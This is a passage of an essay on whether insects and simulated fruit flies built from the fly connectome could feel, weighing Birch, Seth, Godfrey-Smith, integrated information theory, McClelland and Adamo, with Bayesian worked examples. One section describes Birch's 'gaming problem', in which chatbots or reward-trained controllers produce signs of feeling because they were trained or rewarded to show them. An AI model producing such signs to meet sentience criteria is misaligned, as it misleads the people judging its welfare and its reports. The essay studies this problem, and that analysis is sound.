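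In one experiment they describe, researchers trained bumblebees to forage among artificial flowers, some of which held a model spider and a device that briefly trapped any bee that landed. Afterward the bees often inspected safe flowers and then rejected them, as if they had seen a spider. In other experiments, bumblebees took their own size into account when approaching a gap, and large bees avoided gaps that smaller bees flew through. Honeybees that could opt out of a test did so more often when the test was hard. This might mean that they knew how uncertain they were, but they could also have learned which patterns tended to lead to punishment.

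The review is most useful for identifying a test that researchers have not yet run on flies. When people hear the tones CCCA several times and then CCCC, the last tone breaks the pattern even though it matches the three before it. The human brain's response to this kind of surprise is linked to awareness. A simpler surprise, such as one odd tone in a row of identical ones, produces a response even in unconscious patients. So far researchers have tested flies only with the simpler kind, using flashes of light.

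Chittka and colleagues also answer the objection that an engineer could program all of these behaviors into a robot that feels nothing. They reply that a robot produces the behavior through a different process, with different parts. For example, a machine that recognizes faces doesn't show that people recognize faces without any experience of seeing them. This is a good reply for ordinary robots, but it is weaker for a model built from a fly's own wiring.

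They add that if insects can do all this without experience, it is hard to say what purpose experience serves in people. But insects might do the same things by different means, as robots do, so this argument is less persuasive than the first.

The review isn't independent of the declaration. Chittka signed it and, according to the conference program, *Launch Event*, presented the evidence on insects at the declaration's release. Three of the review's four authors had a grant from Open Philanthropy to fill gaps in the science of insect sentience. These ties don't make the review wrong, but it presents one group of specialists' view of the evidence rather than a survey of the field. These specialists themselves say that researchers who study emotion-like states in insects meet disproportionate skepticism. Birch thinks the idea of widespread animal consciousness has become less controversial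 among scientists, but in 2025 he still listed prominent neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who reject or doubt it.

### Whether the declaration covers simulated flies

All three claims in the declaration are about animals. Neither the declaration nor its background document mentions computers, robots or brain emulations. One supporter told Quanta Magazine that people have much more in common with other animals than with "things like ChatGPT".

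The third claim could be extended to machines, since it rests on the possibility of experience and not on anything special about animals, but the extension would need its own evidence. The 536 signatories judged that living insects might feel, and someone can accept this and still share Seth's doubts about simulated brains. Their signatures therefore don't support taking seriously the possibility that Eon's fly feels.

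Birch extends the idea to machines in *The Edge of Sentience*, a book he finished four months before the declaration. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after more research is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it in ways that could call for precautions.

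Birch thinks a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect would be a sentience candidate if it behaved in the ways that make the living insect one. Experience might depend on finer details that the emulation leaves out, but he thinks we shouldn't risk assuming it does. A perfect emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would not yet be a candidate, because the worm isn't one.

Eon's virtual fly, which has no nerve cord and can't learn, doesn't meet this standard. The untrained models that include the nerve cord come closer, but they can't yet walk on their own. One could reasonably call these models investigation priorities, since better versions might meet the standard.

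Birch also warns about what he calls the gaming problem. A chatbot trained on human writing can produce the signs that people take as evidence of feeling, because its training data is full of descriptions of them. He thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations don't have this problem, so signs of feeling in them should count as much as they do in the animal. But many of the 2026 flies aren't pure emulations. If a programmer rewards a trained controller for tending a simulated wound, the wound-tending reflects the reward. Birch's rule covers this case, because it discounts any sign that a system or its designer may have produced to meet the criteria.

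### Precautions for brain emulation

Birch told 80,000 Hours that "err on the side of caution" is too vague to guide anyone, since it could mean a tiny gesture or a complete change in how people live. He wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk. He would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

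For machines, Birch adds the run-ahead principle, under which rules on sentient AI should be stricter than today's technology would justify, to account for where the technology could credibly go. A breakthrough might come suddenly from a company working in secret, leaving no time for public debate. Birch also worries that people won't take the risk seriously, because a virtual insect can't argue on its own behalf. In 2024 he warned that emulated animals could become "playthings of their creators". Two years later, programmers used models built from the fly's wiring to play Doom and Super Mario.

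He proposes a licensing scheme for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. To get a license, a company would have to follow a code of good practice. Birch suggests that the code should require it to

- justify the work to an independent panel,
- publish at once any behavior that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal, and
- disclose how many possible candidates it is creating, and of what kind.

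The model is the regulation of animal research in Britain, where scientists must explain and justify their experiments to a panel that keeps the details confidential.

Such a scheme would cover Eon, but it would have missed most of the September 2026 demonstrations. Many came from individuals working at home. A license for companies wouldn't apply to them, and a license for individuals would be difficult to enforce.

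### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who also signed the declaration, wants to go further. In 2021, he called for a global ban until 2050 on what Birch describes as any research that aims to create artificial experience or "knowingly" risks creating it indirectly. Metzinger had spent two years on a European Commission expert group on AI, where he felt that others dismissed long-term risks as science fiction. He fears a "suffering explosion", in which people, perhaps without realizing it, create vast numbers of artificial beings that suffer.

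Birch takes the proposed ban seriously, and compares it to a chance to go back to the 1950s and stop the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens before it spread. A suffering explosion might be easy to prevent and very hard to reverse. But he finds the word "knowingly" odd, since a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely is still reckless. With that wording, the ban would apply to Eon, because Andregg has said that his virtual fly may have experiences, but not to someone who ran the same program and was sure that it felt nothing.

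One could instead ban every project with a clear path to creating a sentience candidate. The ban would cover emulating the nervous system of any animal that is itself a candidate, including flies. Birch objects mainly because people would lose the benefits of this research. He sees little commercial value in emulating animals, but researchers could manipulate an emulated brain far more precisely than a living one, and emulations might eventually replace some animal experiments. If licensing can reduce the risk enough, a ban does more harm than necessary. He leans toward licensing but wants citizens to debate both.

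Replacing animal experiments with experiments on emulations doesn't remove the risk of suffering if the emulations are themselves sentience candidates, and an emulation can be put through the same experiment a million times. Birch accepts this and says that research on emulations would need rules similar to those for research on living animals. Such rules would do little for emulated flies in places where the law ignores insects. He makes the same point about the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious machines the legal protections that other sentient beings have, since those protections could be almost nonexistent.

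Matt Webb is uneasy about the September demonstrations for a different reason, their lack of respect. He thinks the fly connectome is probably not sentient, and he doesn't want the experiments to stop. But the wiring came from a living animal, and he thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He also asks what people will do with a cat's connectome if they get used to treating a fly's as a toy. He eats meat and accepts animal testing, and he asks for something like the gratitude he tries to feel for his food.

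## Whether an exact computer copy of a fly would feel anything

Nobody today can build a computer model whose neurons do exactly what one fly's neurons do. But imagining such a model, and assuming that flies feel, sets aside doubts about whether insects are sentient and whether the model is missing synapses. The remaining question is whether running the right program on a computer is enough for experience.

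An exact copy of a fly has to respond as the fly would have responded, whatever happens to it. A recording of the fly's neural activity would not meet this standard. If a computer stored every spike from an hour of the fly's life and replayed them, the activity would match perfectly, but a new shadow overhead would not change the replay.

Even matching every response may not be enough. Let $x$ be the fly's present state and $w$ any sequence of things that might happen to it next. If $\delta^*(x,w)$ is the state the fly ends up in, and $o$ gives the behavior that goes with each state, then

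$$b_x(w) = o(\delta^*(x,w))$$

is what the fly would do after $w$. In principle, a table could list $b_x(w)$ for every $w$. With ten possible inputs at each of 100 moments, it would need $10^{100}$ entries just for sequences of that length. A robot that looked up each move in the table would behave like the fly in every situation, but nothing inside it would resemble the fly's brain.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a version of computational functionalism that excludes the recording and normally the table too, although their earlier theory treated the table and the brain as equivalent. They now require that a change to any relevant internal part, such as silencing a neuron, have the same effects in the copy as in the fly. The parts must also play a causal role in the machine, so labeling a rock's atoms as parts of a fly's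 brain would not make the rock equivalent to one.

If experience depends only on this kind of organization, a copy that has it feels whatever the fly feels. Kanai and Ma admit that this conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. The argument is useful because critics who reject the conclusion have to name what the copy lacks.

### How much detail the copy needs

Functionalists who agree that a sufficiently detailed copy would feel can still disagree about how much detail it needs. Birch told 80,000 Hours that we should take seriously what he calls "large-scale computational functionalism", the view that having the right general type of process is enough for feeling. One such process might be a global workspace, which makes selected information available to many parts of the brain at once. If a process of this type gives the fly its experience, a model much rougher than an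 exact copy could feel too.

A stricter functionalist would require each simulated neuron to turn inputs into outputs as the fly's neuron does, by any method. The strictest would also require the simulation to reproduce the steps inside each neuron, because they think experience depends on that computation. Birch gives an example from the worm *C. elegans*, which steers toward attractive odors. In one of its neurons, one part of the axon tracks the position of the worm's head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the odor, and the neuron combines the two. A formula that gave the right output without these steps would meet the first requirement but not the second.

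Many neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao to argue that artificial neurons would have to detect it in more places than is feasible.

No copy could match an animal down to the last ion, so functionalists also need to say how much error they can accept. Let $d_K$ measure how far the copy's organization differs from the fly's, and $d_Q$ how far its experience differs. Kanai and Ma consider the assumption that

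$$d_Q \le L\,d_K$$

for some constant $L$. Small errors in the copy then make only small differences to its experience, unless $L$ is very large. If a slight chemical change could transform what the fly feels, $d_K$ would have to include the chemistry. Nobody knows how to measure $d_Q$, so this states the disagreement about detail precisely without resolving it.

Seth describes new methods for measuring whether a system's fine details add anything to predictions about its larger-scale behavior. In ordinary computers, these details add nothing, because engineers design programs to run the same way on different machines. If experiments showed that the chemistry inside fly neurons also added nothing to predictions of their spikes, functionalists would have a good reason to accept a copy that reproduced only the spikes.

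### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers has an influential argument that silicon could support experience. He imagines replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input as the cells would have, until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves as before throughout. If the person's experience has gone by the end, either it vanished suddenly when one cell among billions was replaced, or it faded while the person kept describing vivid colors and sharp pains. Chalmers thinks it is more plausible that the experience survives.

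A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so replacing them at one per second would take about 39 hours. Afterward, the fly would still extend its proboscis for sugar and run from shadows. A sudden loss of experience seems as odd in a fly as in a person, since no single neuron is likely to determine whether either feels anything.

Gradual fading is much less odd in a fly than in a human. It is strange in a human because a person whose reasoning is intact would sincerely insist that a pain was as bad as ever while feeling almost nothing. A fly doesn't describe its experience and presumably has no beliefs about it, so the sweetness of sugar could fade away completely without leaving the fly with a false belief.

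A functionalist might point to the fly's choices instead. If the fly used to return to a place because it enjoyed being there, it would be strange for it to keep returning once it no longer enjoyed it. Someone who holds the biological view can answer that the silicon parts now send the signals that living cells used to send, and those signals move the fly's legs whether or not it feels anything.

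Functionalists have a stronger case if they argue from people to flies. If the argument works for people, silicon parts can support experience, and it would take some special reason to rule this out in a fly. Flies can't report what they experience, which doesn't defeat the argument but does mean that the fly case adds no support of its own, so the argument depends entirely on the human version.

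The philosopher Ned Block objects that the human version of the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If experience depends on living cells, then replacing them changes experience, even if behavior stays the same. Seth adds that the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person feeling it change.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that silicon parts could work exactly like the neurons they replace. A silicon part might respond a millisecond late, or two parts might fire slightly out of step, and these differences would accumulate. Chalmers has replied that a cell never gives exactly the same response twice, so a replacement only has to stay within the cell's normal range. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through their own activity, so small differences compound.

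Chalmers has the stronger argument, at least about drift. Two living flies that started identical would also drift apart, and nobody would conclude that one had stopped feeling. Godfrey-Smith shows that experience might change during the replacement, but he would need a further reason to think that it disappears.

The silicon fly also differs from the computer copy. The replacement procedure ends with a fly's body containing 140,000 small devices, each physically connected to its neighbors. In the copy, a processor updates numbers in memory that stand for neurons. A functionalist can extend the procedure to cover the copy by merging neighboring devices, a few at a time, until one processor performs all their functions. But anyone who thinks experience depends on the physical arrangement of the parts will say the merging destroys the experience.

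### Electrical rhythms in the fly's brain

Godfrey-Smith thinks that a machine with fly-like experience would need different hardware from today's computers. He points out that neurons signal particular other neurons across synapses, and that large groups of neurons also take part in electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. These rhythms depend partly on ions that cross cell membranes without triggering a spike.

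Some of his evidence comes from flies. In 2003, van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape across a fly's field of view and recorded a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. Reward affected this rhythm, and a sleep-like state made it much weaker. Neither affected a slower wave in the same brain.

Grabowska and colleagues followed this up in 2020 by showing flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and at first their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies associated the smaller object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the faster rhythm became synchronized with its flicker.

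Godfrey-Smith also sees a link between these rhythms and what experience is like. At any moment, a person's sights, bodily sensations, mood and energy combine into one overall feeling. A pattern that spreads across the brain and can be disturbed by every sense would naturally have this combined character. He concludes that a machine would need to physically have such patterns, not just model them, to feel anything. It wouldn't necessarily have to be alive or contain the same materials as a fly.

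But an exact copy would also simulate the rhythms. If they matter because they help some neurons respond and hold others back, the simulated rhythms would do the same to the simulated neurons. Godfrey-Smith needs a reason why the physical rhythm matters apart from its effects on neurons. The fly experiments don't provide one, because they link the rhythm to attention, and the copy would pay attention in the same way.

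Block raised a different problem. Modern electric lights flicker at many frequencies, which might disturb the brain's rhythms. Block asked why the lights don't obviously affect experience if those rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

### Metabolism and staying alive

Seth argues more broadly that experience depends on life. He starts from the theory that brains perceive by predicting sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. Some predictions are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it alive. Seth thinks emotions and moods, the experiences that feel good or bad, come from this kind of regulation.

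Each neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts and maintaining its own boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Some spikes may protect a neuron from a buildup of damaging chemicals, so its signaling is hard to separate from its upkeep. Seth suggests that perception and metabolism may both minimize the same physical quantity, called free energy, although he acknowledges that researchers still debate this.

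Unlike a living thing, a computer doesn't rebuild itself, and whether it keeps running doesn't depend on what it calculates. When the simulated fly starves, a number in memory goes down, but the computer loses nothing it needs to keep running. If Seth is right that only living things can have experiences, the copy feels nothing, however accurately it reproduces the fly's neural spikes.

Seth's comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which leaves the computer dry, supports his argument less than it seems to. He agrees that simulating a computation can amount to carrying it out, since a program that simulates a pocket calculator does add. The comparison therefore works only if experience is more like rain than like addition, which functionalists deny.

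Functionalists can also ask which property of living tissue would produce feeling. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Kanai and Ma say that if metabolism matters, its defenders have to explain what it contributes. In the case of the protective spikes, a modeler could add a variable for the damaging chemicals to each simulated neuron and let it trigger spikes at the right times. An accurate copy must therefore include some facts about metabolism, but the spikes don't show that it must have a metabolism of its own.

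Seth can reply that a simulation of metabolism is still only a simulation, and that he is offering an explanation of why experiences feel good or bad, which functionalists also need. He doesn't claim to have disproved functionalism. He also doesn't think that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes those that are. He mentions that conscious creatures may be those that combine many kinds of signals to guide their survival. An exact copy of a fly would combine signals in the same way, so if the fly felt something and the copy didn't, the reason would have to be that the fly is alive.

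### Cause and effect inside the computer

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives another reason to deny that the copy feels. It says that experience depends on how a system's physical parts together constrain the system's own past and future states. The theory is therefore neither functionalist nor tied to biology. Researchers determine whether a system forms a single whole by calculating how much of this causal power it would lose if it were cut into parts. If the system would lose none under some cut, its integrated information is zero, and the system as a whole has no experience.

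*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four logic gates, the simple switches inside a computer chip, that together form a single whole. A computer made of 117 gates can simulate the four perfectly, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. Small groups of its gates do form wholes, but these stay the same whatever the computer simulates.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about simulation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, and say it might hold even for a program that simulates every neuron in a person's brain. By the same reasoning, a computer simulating the fly would have no more of the fly's experience than the same computer running a spreadsheet.

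Matching the fly's internal states isn't enough either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems, each with three units, that respond to inputs in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The units are connected differently in each system, so the theory assigns them different causal structures and therefore different experiences, if they have any.

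In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little integrated information, because each circuit element connects to only a few others. A fly's neurons often have far more connections.

Kanai and Ma question whether a computer should be analyzed gate by gate, as the theory's supporters usually do, because treating groups of many gates as the parts might describe the machine's own organization better. The theory also says that a system can have experience at only one level of detail, the level at which it is most integrated. Without that rule, the simulated neurons might support experience even if the gates beneath them formed a different structure. Kanai and Ma point out that the theory's conclusion about simulations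 depends on this rule, though they don't claim that the rule is false.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan argues against integrated information theory with a thought experiment in which simulated neurons gradually replace a person's living ones. The theory implies that the person's experience would disappear while their behavior stayed the same. Supporters can accept this, since they never thought behavior was a reliable guide to experience.

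It is harder to accept that, on their view, engineers could design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness, a consequence noted in *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. With the right physical connections, a device that did very little could then have a richer experience than a fly. The calculation for the 117-gate computer is clear, but it bears on whether the simulated fly would feel anything only if the theory behind it is right.

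### Birch's middle position

Birch doesn't choose between these theories, which is why he ranks the living fly above its software copy but still treats an accurate copy as a sentience candidate. An exact copy certainly reproduces the relevant neural activity, so only two uncertainties remain: whether flies feel ($F$), and whether a computer is enough if they do ($C$). The chance that the copy inherits the fly's experience is

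$$P(F) \times P(C \mid F).$$

Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that flies feel, and a 50 percent chance that an exact computer copy would feel if flies do, would give the copy a 20 percent chance of feeling. The copy's chance can't be higher than the fly's, because the copy can inherit experience only if the fly has it. Birch gives no numbers of his own.

How likely someone thinks the copy is to feel, compared with the fly, depends on why they think flies feel. A person convinced by the midbrain argument, which is about what the brain does, may think the copy is nearly as likely to feel as the fly. Godfrey-Smith takes the possibility of feeling in flies seriously because their brains have electrical rhythms that he thinks matter. An ordinary computer doesn't have these rhythms, so finding them in flies does little to raise the chance that the copy feels.

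It would therefore be a mistake to apply a standard discount for software to a probability from a survey of insect researchers, because the size of the discount depends on what each person thinks makes the fly feel. Birch's position is most useful to people who are unsure about this, including Birch, who gives no single theory of consciousness more than an even chance of being correct.

### Agnosticism

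Tom McClelland, the Cambridge philosopher who criticized Eon's talk of uploading, thinks we can't justify even a rough probability. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), he mentions computer emulations of *C. elegans* and larval fruit flies, and asks whether we should consider them conscious if we had reason to think the animals were. His main argument concerns a more advanced AI with every feature that scientists would count as strong evidence of consciousness in an organism, but an exact copy of a fly raises the same problem if flies feel.

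The argument's first premise is that nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that shows why a brain process comes with experience when it could have happened without any. The second is that nobody can justify a verdict on the advanced AI without such an explanation. Suppose experiments show that people are conscious of information when it enters a global workspace. The workspace might be enough for experience wherever it occurs, or only in a living body. Every experiment so far fits both possibilities, because every subject was alive. McClelland calls this an "epistemic wall".

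He thinks there is no real evidence either way, rather than a balance of evidence for and against, because a feature that counts as a sign of experience in an animal may not count as one in a machine.

A functionalist can object that McClelland's limit on inferences about consciousness is arbitrary. He allows cautious inferences from people to other animals, although we have no deep explanation of animal consciousness either. A human brain and a fly's brain differ enormously, while the fly and its copy have the same neural organization. The functionalist can therefore ask why evidence from people should support conclusions about the fly but not about its copy.

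McClelland could reasonably answer that a fly has living tissue as well as some of the same brain functions as a person, so we can argue from people to flies without deciding which of the two matters for feeling. We can't do that with the copy, which has only the functions. This answer justifies caution about the copy, but it doesn't show that the copy's resemblance to the fly is no evidence that it feels. If functionalism has some chance of being true, and flies feel, the copy has some chance of feeling too. An agnostic can reject this conclusion only by refusing to assign any probability to functionalism.

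Birch requires positive evidence before he calls something a sentience candidate, so McClelland's argument directly challenges his position. Birch can reply that the evidence about living flies, together with a realistic chance that functionalism is true, is enough. Their positions may be closer in practice, because McClelland thinks that what matters morally is whether experiences feel good or bad, and that we can learn enough about this in machines to guide our decisions while remaining agnostic about consciousness.

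### What each position says about today's models

Someone who thinks the general type of process is enough for experience can't rule out experience in today's simulated flies just because they lack detail. But the simulation still has to carry out that process. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the neurons carry out only part of a decision, since a separate program does the steering. Eon's fly has no learning or hunger on which to base a decision.

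A functionalist who requires accurate neurons has a clearer reason to say no. Both brain models give every neuron the same electrical constants, so the simulated neurons can't respond to their inputs as a fly's varied neurons do. Anyone who requires a simulation to reproduce the steps inside each neuron would also reject these models because each simulated neuron is a single point with no internal structure. Kanai and Ma don't claim that any present digital system has the organization they require.

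McClelland doesn't extend his agnosticism to current AI. He thinks the doubts about it are well founded and withholding judgment would be "unnecessarily cautious". Simplified flies lack the full set of features that makes his imagined AI hard to judge. Birch's standard also excludes Eon's fly, though a better model could meet it.

Godfrey-Smith and Seth think a program on an ordinary computer would still lack something needed for feeling, even if it simulated more neurons, chemicals or behavior. Godfrey-Smith would look for new hardware with brain-like electrical patterns, and Seth would look for something closer to a living thing.

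According to integrated information theory, whether a simulation feels anything depends on the chip and not the program, so the answer is the same for Eon's fly and the exact copy if they run on the same computer. The answer could be different for a crude model built as a physical circuit, with a separate device for each neuron and real connections between them. Under the theory, such a circuit might have more conscious experience than a perfect simulation on an ordinary computer, even if it behaved much less like a fly.

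## What a successful fly model can and cannot test

The simulated flies of 2026 can walk, groom and feed. None of these behaviors is among the eight criteria for pain, the evidence for insect play, or the findings about insects that accompanied the New York Declaration. A model can therefore reproduce all three behaviors without changing how likely it is that flies feel.

### What the models have reproduced so far

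The table compares what simulated flies do with the behaviors that researchers have offered as evidence of feeling in living insects.

| Behavior | Do researchers count it as evidence of feeling? | Has a fly model reproduced it? | How? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No | Yes | Trained or engineered controllers, which work even with a worm's wiring |
| Grooming the antennae | No | Yes | The wiring selects the action and a separate controller moves the legs |
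| Extending the proboscis to sugar | No | Yes | Measured wiring and one fitted constant |
| Escaping a looming object | No, if it is a simple reflex | Partly | The wiring excites the escape neuron, but the jump needs a hand-added connection |
| Finding food by smell | No | Yes | A hand-written steering rule |
| Avoiding an odor after punishment | Weak evidence at most | Yes | Adjusted wiring, a punishment signal from the modelers and the same steering rule |
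| Learning despite a gap between cue and harm | Yes | No | |
| Hypersensitivity after losing a leg | Sometimes, as a parallel to human nerve pain | No | |
| Accepting heat for richer sugar | Yes | No | |
| Staying agitated after a shadow passes | Yes, for an emotion-like state | Only as an equation | One quantity that builds up and fades |
| Tending an injury | Yes | No | |
| Rolling balls or riding a carousel | Yes, for pleasure | No | |

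The models have reproduced the behaviors that tell us least about feeling, because modelers usually start with short, repetitive actions whose circuits biologists already know. But researchers who study feeling in insects look for behavior that is hard to explain with a simple circuit. Eon's fly is not capable of context-dependent learning or long-term changes in behavior to avoid harm, both of which Rethink Priorities' *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3* counts as better evidence of sentience.

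Andregg did cite taste as a sign that his virtual fly was conscious, but he was talking about a program. In the debate about living insects, it is mostly skeptics who cite walking and feeding. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, points out that some insects walk on damaged limbs and some keep feeding while another animal eats them. She has seen injured cockroaches eat their own internal organs. How an injured insect walks or feeds may therefore bear on whether it feels pain, but no one has injured the simulated flies. Similarly, a fly's continued grooming of a wound would count as evidence, but Eon's fly only wipes virtual dust off its antennae.

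The compass ring in the central complex comes closest to being an exception. An earlier model reproduced the ring's activity, and the midbrain argument depends heavily on the central complex. But the ring's activity isn't a behavior, and it is evidence of feeling only for someone who already accepts the midbrain argument.

### Robots that act as if they were in pain

If modelers get further and build a simulated fly that tends its wounds, that might be a reason to doubt that real flies feel pain. Shelley Adamo's 2016 paper *Do insects feel pain?*, which draws on robotics as well as philosophy, biology and evolution, suggests that it would be. If a robot that feels nothing can behave as if it were in pain, the behavior doesn't require pain, so an insect that behaves the same way may feel nothing either.

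Adamo's 2019 paper describes several such machines. One robot, programmed to feed and to survive, normally accepted low-quality food but took only the good food when there were signs of an artificial predator. Adamo compares this to an experiment in which honeybees became more likely to reject an ambiguous stimulus after being shaken, which some researchers took as a sign of emotion. A robotic rat had a "discomfort" signal that switched on when it was wet, and it learned to solve a water maze, as laboratory rats do. Characters in the video game Fallout 4 limp and guard their wounds.

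### How much a mindless model should change the estimate

Let $F$ stand for "flies feel" and $B$ for a behavior such as tending a wound. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that flies feel. They expect the behavior with probability 0.9 if flies feel and 0.3 if they don't. After seeing a fly tend its wound, they should believe that flies feel with probability

$$P(F \mid B) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43.$$

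Then a modeler builds a simulated fly that feels nothing and tends its wounds in the same way. This shows that the behavior is easier to produce without feeling than they had thought, so they raise 0.3 to 0.8. The result becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

The model removes nearly all of the evidence of feeling that the behavior provided, but it isn't evidence that flies lack feeling. Even if the behavior were just as likely without feeling as with it, the probability that flies feel would return to 0.2 and go no lower.

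Walking is different because a fly would walk whether or not it felt anything. Seeing it walk therefore leaves the probability at 0.2, and reproducing walking in a simulation removes no evidence of feeling. So the models of 2026 haven't weakened the case for feeling in flies. They would do so only if they reproduced behaviors from the lower half of the table.

Defenders of insect sentience rarely rely on a single behavior. The blog post *Are insects sentient?* (2023) quotes the bee researcher Lars Chittka, who argues that the probability of sentience rises as pieces of evidence accumulate. With the original figures, a second independent behavior of the same strength would raise the probability from 0.43 to 0.69. If mindless models could reproduce both behaviors, so that each had a probability of 0.8 in an insect without feeling, the two together would raise it only from 0.2 to 0.24. Even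 a long list of behaviors is therefore weak evidence if simple machines can produce all of them. The behaviors also have to be independent, because the second adds little to the first if one simple mechanism would produce both.

Adamo also has an argument for starting below 0.2. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a fly has few of them. Adamo estimates that even 100 extra neurons for feeling pain would increase the energy use of a fly's brain by 0.1 percent. In proportion to the whole brain, one more neuron adds about a million times as much to a fly's energy use as to a person's. If a circuit without feeling produces the same behavior using less energy, she argues, evolution should favor it. Someone who lowered their starting figure to 0.1 for this reason would end up at 0.11 after seeing both the wounded fly and the mindless model.

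This argument assumes that pain needs extra neurons or extra wiring. Klein and Barron think experience comes from the processing an insect already uses to guide its movements, in which case it would need neither. They also say it is straightforward to explain why pain would be useful, and quote Elwood (2016), who works on crustaceans, on the finely tuned decisions animals make when they weigh harm against other needs. Adamo can answer that her robots make such decisions too. But the resources a machine uses to make a decision are weak evidence of what a fly would need to make the same one.

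### Is the model mindless, and does it work like a fly?

The step from 0.3 to 0.8 assumes that the model feels nothing. That is safe to assume about a video game character that limps because a programmer animated it that way, but less safe for a detailed model of a fly's brain. Someone only half convinced that the model feels nothing might raise 0.3 only to 0.55, which gives a probability of 0.29.

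Adamo sees no reason why a robot couldn't feel if its artificial networks had the same kinds of connections that produce emotions in people. In *Subjective experience in insects* (2016), she objects that Klein and Barron's definition of experience is so broad that it could cover some modern robots. But anyone who accepted that definition could no longer use those robots as examples of behavior without feeling.

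The philosopher John Danaher reasons in the opposite direction from Adamo. According to *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024), Danaher holds that if a robot behaves like an animal we recognize as having moral status, we should assume the robot has that status too. His claim is about how to treat the robot, so it doesn't show that the robot feels. But it does show that matching behavior alone doesn't determine whether to doubt that the animal feels or to give the robot the benefit of the doubt.

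One can also accept that the robot is mindless but reply that what a programmer can build may be a poor guide to what evolution built. A programmer can write "if damaged, limp" in a single line, without giving the robot any other reason to limp. Evolution had to work with the nervous systems animals already had, and it may have arrived at the same behavior through processes that involve feeling. Chittka and colleagues similarly say that robots and insects behave alike for different reasons.

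These replies apply to different models. A more faithful model shows more about how a fly produces the behavior, but it is harder to assume that the model is mindless. The two brain models behind the 2026 flies may be crude enough for most people to call them mindless, but where the behavior comes from a trained controller or a hand-written rule, it shows little about flies.

Examples from living nervous systems avoid part of this problem because those systems evolved. Adamo describes experiments in which patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons received painful laser pulses and moved as soon as they felt pain. Activity in the insula and the amygdala, two regions that process harm, began more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movements. Adamo concludes that the brain registers harm before the person feels it, and adds that this early activity can affect behavior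 for a long time without being enough for pain.

In another example, a hungry *C. elegans* worm tolerates octanol, a chemical it normally avoids, for longer than a well-fed one before retreating. Oressia Zalucki and colleagues at the University of Queensland attribute this trade-off to a circuit of just five neurons. Two detect the food and the octanol, two adjust the response, and one passes on the command to move. Mammals have similar circuits for reflexes they do not feel. *The conscious nematode* also questions whether such behavior in worms meets the criterion for a motivational trade-off, because one reflex may be inhibiting another.

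If five neurons can produce a trade-off between food and a noxious chemical, trade-offs in general are weaker evidence of feeling than they seem. The bees in the heat experiment used learned cues, so their behavior requires more than this circuit. Researchers could use a good insect model to find out how much more.

### From the behavior to the mechanism

Klein and Barron don't think any behavioral test alone will ever distinguish animals that have experience from those that don't. They want to know both what an animal can do and how its brain does it. If they are right, a faithful model could be useful even to people who disagree about whether the model feels anything.

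Suppose a model shows exactly which circuit makes a fly tend its wound, and experiments on living flies confirm it. A fly with that circuit will tend its wound whether or not it feels anything, so the behavior adds no evidence of feeling beyond what we have from knowing the circuit. We would still not know whether that kind of circuit is accompanied by feeling in a living fly.

An accurate fly model could make a behavior more or less convincing as evidence of feeling by showing which neurons it depends on. If wound-tending depended on a few neurons in the nerve cord, most people would take it less seriously as a sign of pain. If it stopped when researchers silenced the central complex, and varied with hunger and past experience, anyone who accepts the midbrain argument would take it more seriously. Adamo's robots, by contrast, can only make behavior less convincing as evidence of feeling.

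Researchers can test part of Adamo's case from the wiring diagram, without a simulation. She thinks human pain depends on a network that combines sensation, emotion, memory and thought. In insects, the mushroom bodies and the central complex both process harmful stimuli, but according to Adamo they have few output neurons and no direct connections to each other. She acknowledged in 2019 that studies of the whole brain might reveal more integration. Kopel's analysis of the wiring makes the two regions look less separate than Adamo suggested, though it doesn't show that the connection between them carries anything like pain.

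### Three probabilities, from the fly to the computer

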